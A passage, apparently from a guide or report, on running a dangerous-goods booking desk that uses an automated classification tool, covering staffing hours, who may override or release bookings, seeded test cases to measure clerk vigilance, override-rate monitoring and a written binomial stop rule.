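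The spare hours are for busy weeks. With 25 per cent more bookings, the clerks would need about 74 of their 75 hours and the specialist about 19 of 20. If bookings rise further, the carrier has to find more trained people or let cargo wait, because the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the checks were shortened.

The plan saves little labour. If the desk used to spend 12 minutes on each booking, it needed 80 hours a week and now needs 74. Saving three minutes per booking, as assumed earlier, would have cut 20 hours. A carrier buying the tool mainly to reduce staff should do this calculation before it signs the contract.

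Any clerk may reject the tool's answer, hold a booking or move it to a stricter route without asking anyone. Only the specialist may move a booking to a lighter route or release one that failed the rule engine's checks, and only after recording the provision that shows the engine is wrong. If the specialist made the original classification, another qualified person must review the release. Sales staff and the ship's planner can't release anything.

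Clerks also need to know which differences don't matter, or they will hold up cargo over trivia. IATA's *Accepting Dangerous Goods* says minor discrepancies that don't compromise safety aren't errors and shouldn't cause a rejection. It advises unsure staff to have a colleague or manager review the decision.

The booking system should keep every container off the load list until its check is complete. If the check isn't finished by the loading cut-off, the container misses the ship by default, and nobody has to be brave enough to stop it. Suppose 60 uncertain bookings arrive four hours before the cut-off. At 15 minutes per check, three clerks can complete 48, so the other 12 containers wait for the next sailing. The clerks take the bookings in order of arrival so that big customers don't get priority.

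High-hazard bookings need an earlier deadline, perhaps a day before the others, because the specialist may have to ask the shipper for test results. A booking goes back through its route if there is any late change to the UN number, packing group, quantity or segregation group. High-hazard cargo waits if the specialist is away and has no qualified deputy.

### Monitoring and the stop rule

The best source of seeded cases is the tool's own record. The specialist can copy the critical errors from the validation test into invented bookings, changing the customer and product each time. The system must keep these bookings off every load list, and it should tell the clerk the truth as soon as the clerk decides. The clerks should know that seeded cases exist but not be able to recognise them. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent, and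 a desk should likewise retire cases that everyone catches.

Override rates are a useful second measure. If the specialist's blind checks show that the tool gets something wrong, however minor, in 2 per cent of routine bookings, the clerks should be overruling it five or six times a week. A month without an override means they have stopped checking. A sudden rise could mean the tool has got worse or the clerks have stopped trusting it, and the specialist's rulings on the disputed cases will show which. The rate is also worth splitting by hour, since a drop just before each cut-off would show that the check is failing at those times.

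Neither overrides nor 500 blind checks a year can confirm that critical errors are very rare. The blind checks are meant to find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

The stop rule has to be in writing before the tool goes live. For a desk approved on a 90 per cent catch rate, a reasonable rule is to stop if the clerks catch 40 or fewer out of 50 seeded cases. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a result that low if the true catch rate is still 90 per cent.

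| True catch rate | Chance of catching 40 or fewer out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 96% |
| 60% | over 99% |

The rule will almost certainly detect a desk that has started to rely on the tool, but it will miss a fall in the catch rate to 80 per cent nearly half the time. At ten seeded cases a week, each batch takes five weeks, during which a tool with a critical error rate of 0.1 per cent would make about two critical errors. A desk that still catches 90 per cent of seeded errors has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one false stop in a year of ten batches. Managers should apply the rule once per batch, since checking the running total after every case would cause more false stops.

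A carrier that has tested only 3,000 bookings, as in the earlier example, needs a 95 per cent catch rate and a stricter rule. Stopping at 43 or fewer gives a false stop in 1.2 per cent of batches. Showing that clerks catch 95 per cent of errors takes 59 seeded cases in a row without a miss. Even then, they may do worse on real errors, as the airport screeners did with real prohibited items.

Under the earlier rule, a critical error found in use suspends the tool for similar cargo, whatever the seeded score. If the seeding system fails, the desk should suspend the tool for all cargo, because it could not measure how well its own check works.

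During a stop, the booking system hides the tool's answers and the desk classifies by hand. At 12 minutes per booking, that takes 80 of the desk's 95 hours in a normal week. In a week with 25 per cent more bookings, it would take 100 hours, so about 25 bookings would have to wait. The manager who signed for *B*, the number of undetected errors the carrier will accept in a year, should decide when to restart the tool. It must not restart until someone has found the cause and the clerks have passed a fresh batch of seeded cases with the tool's answers showing.
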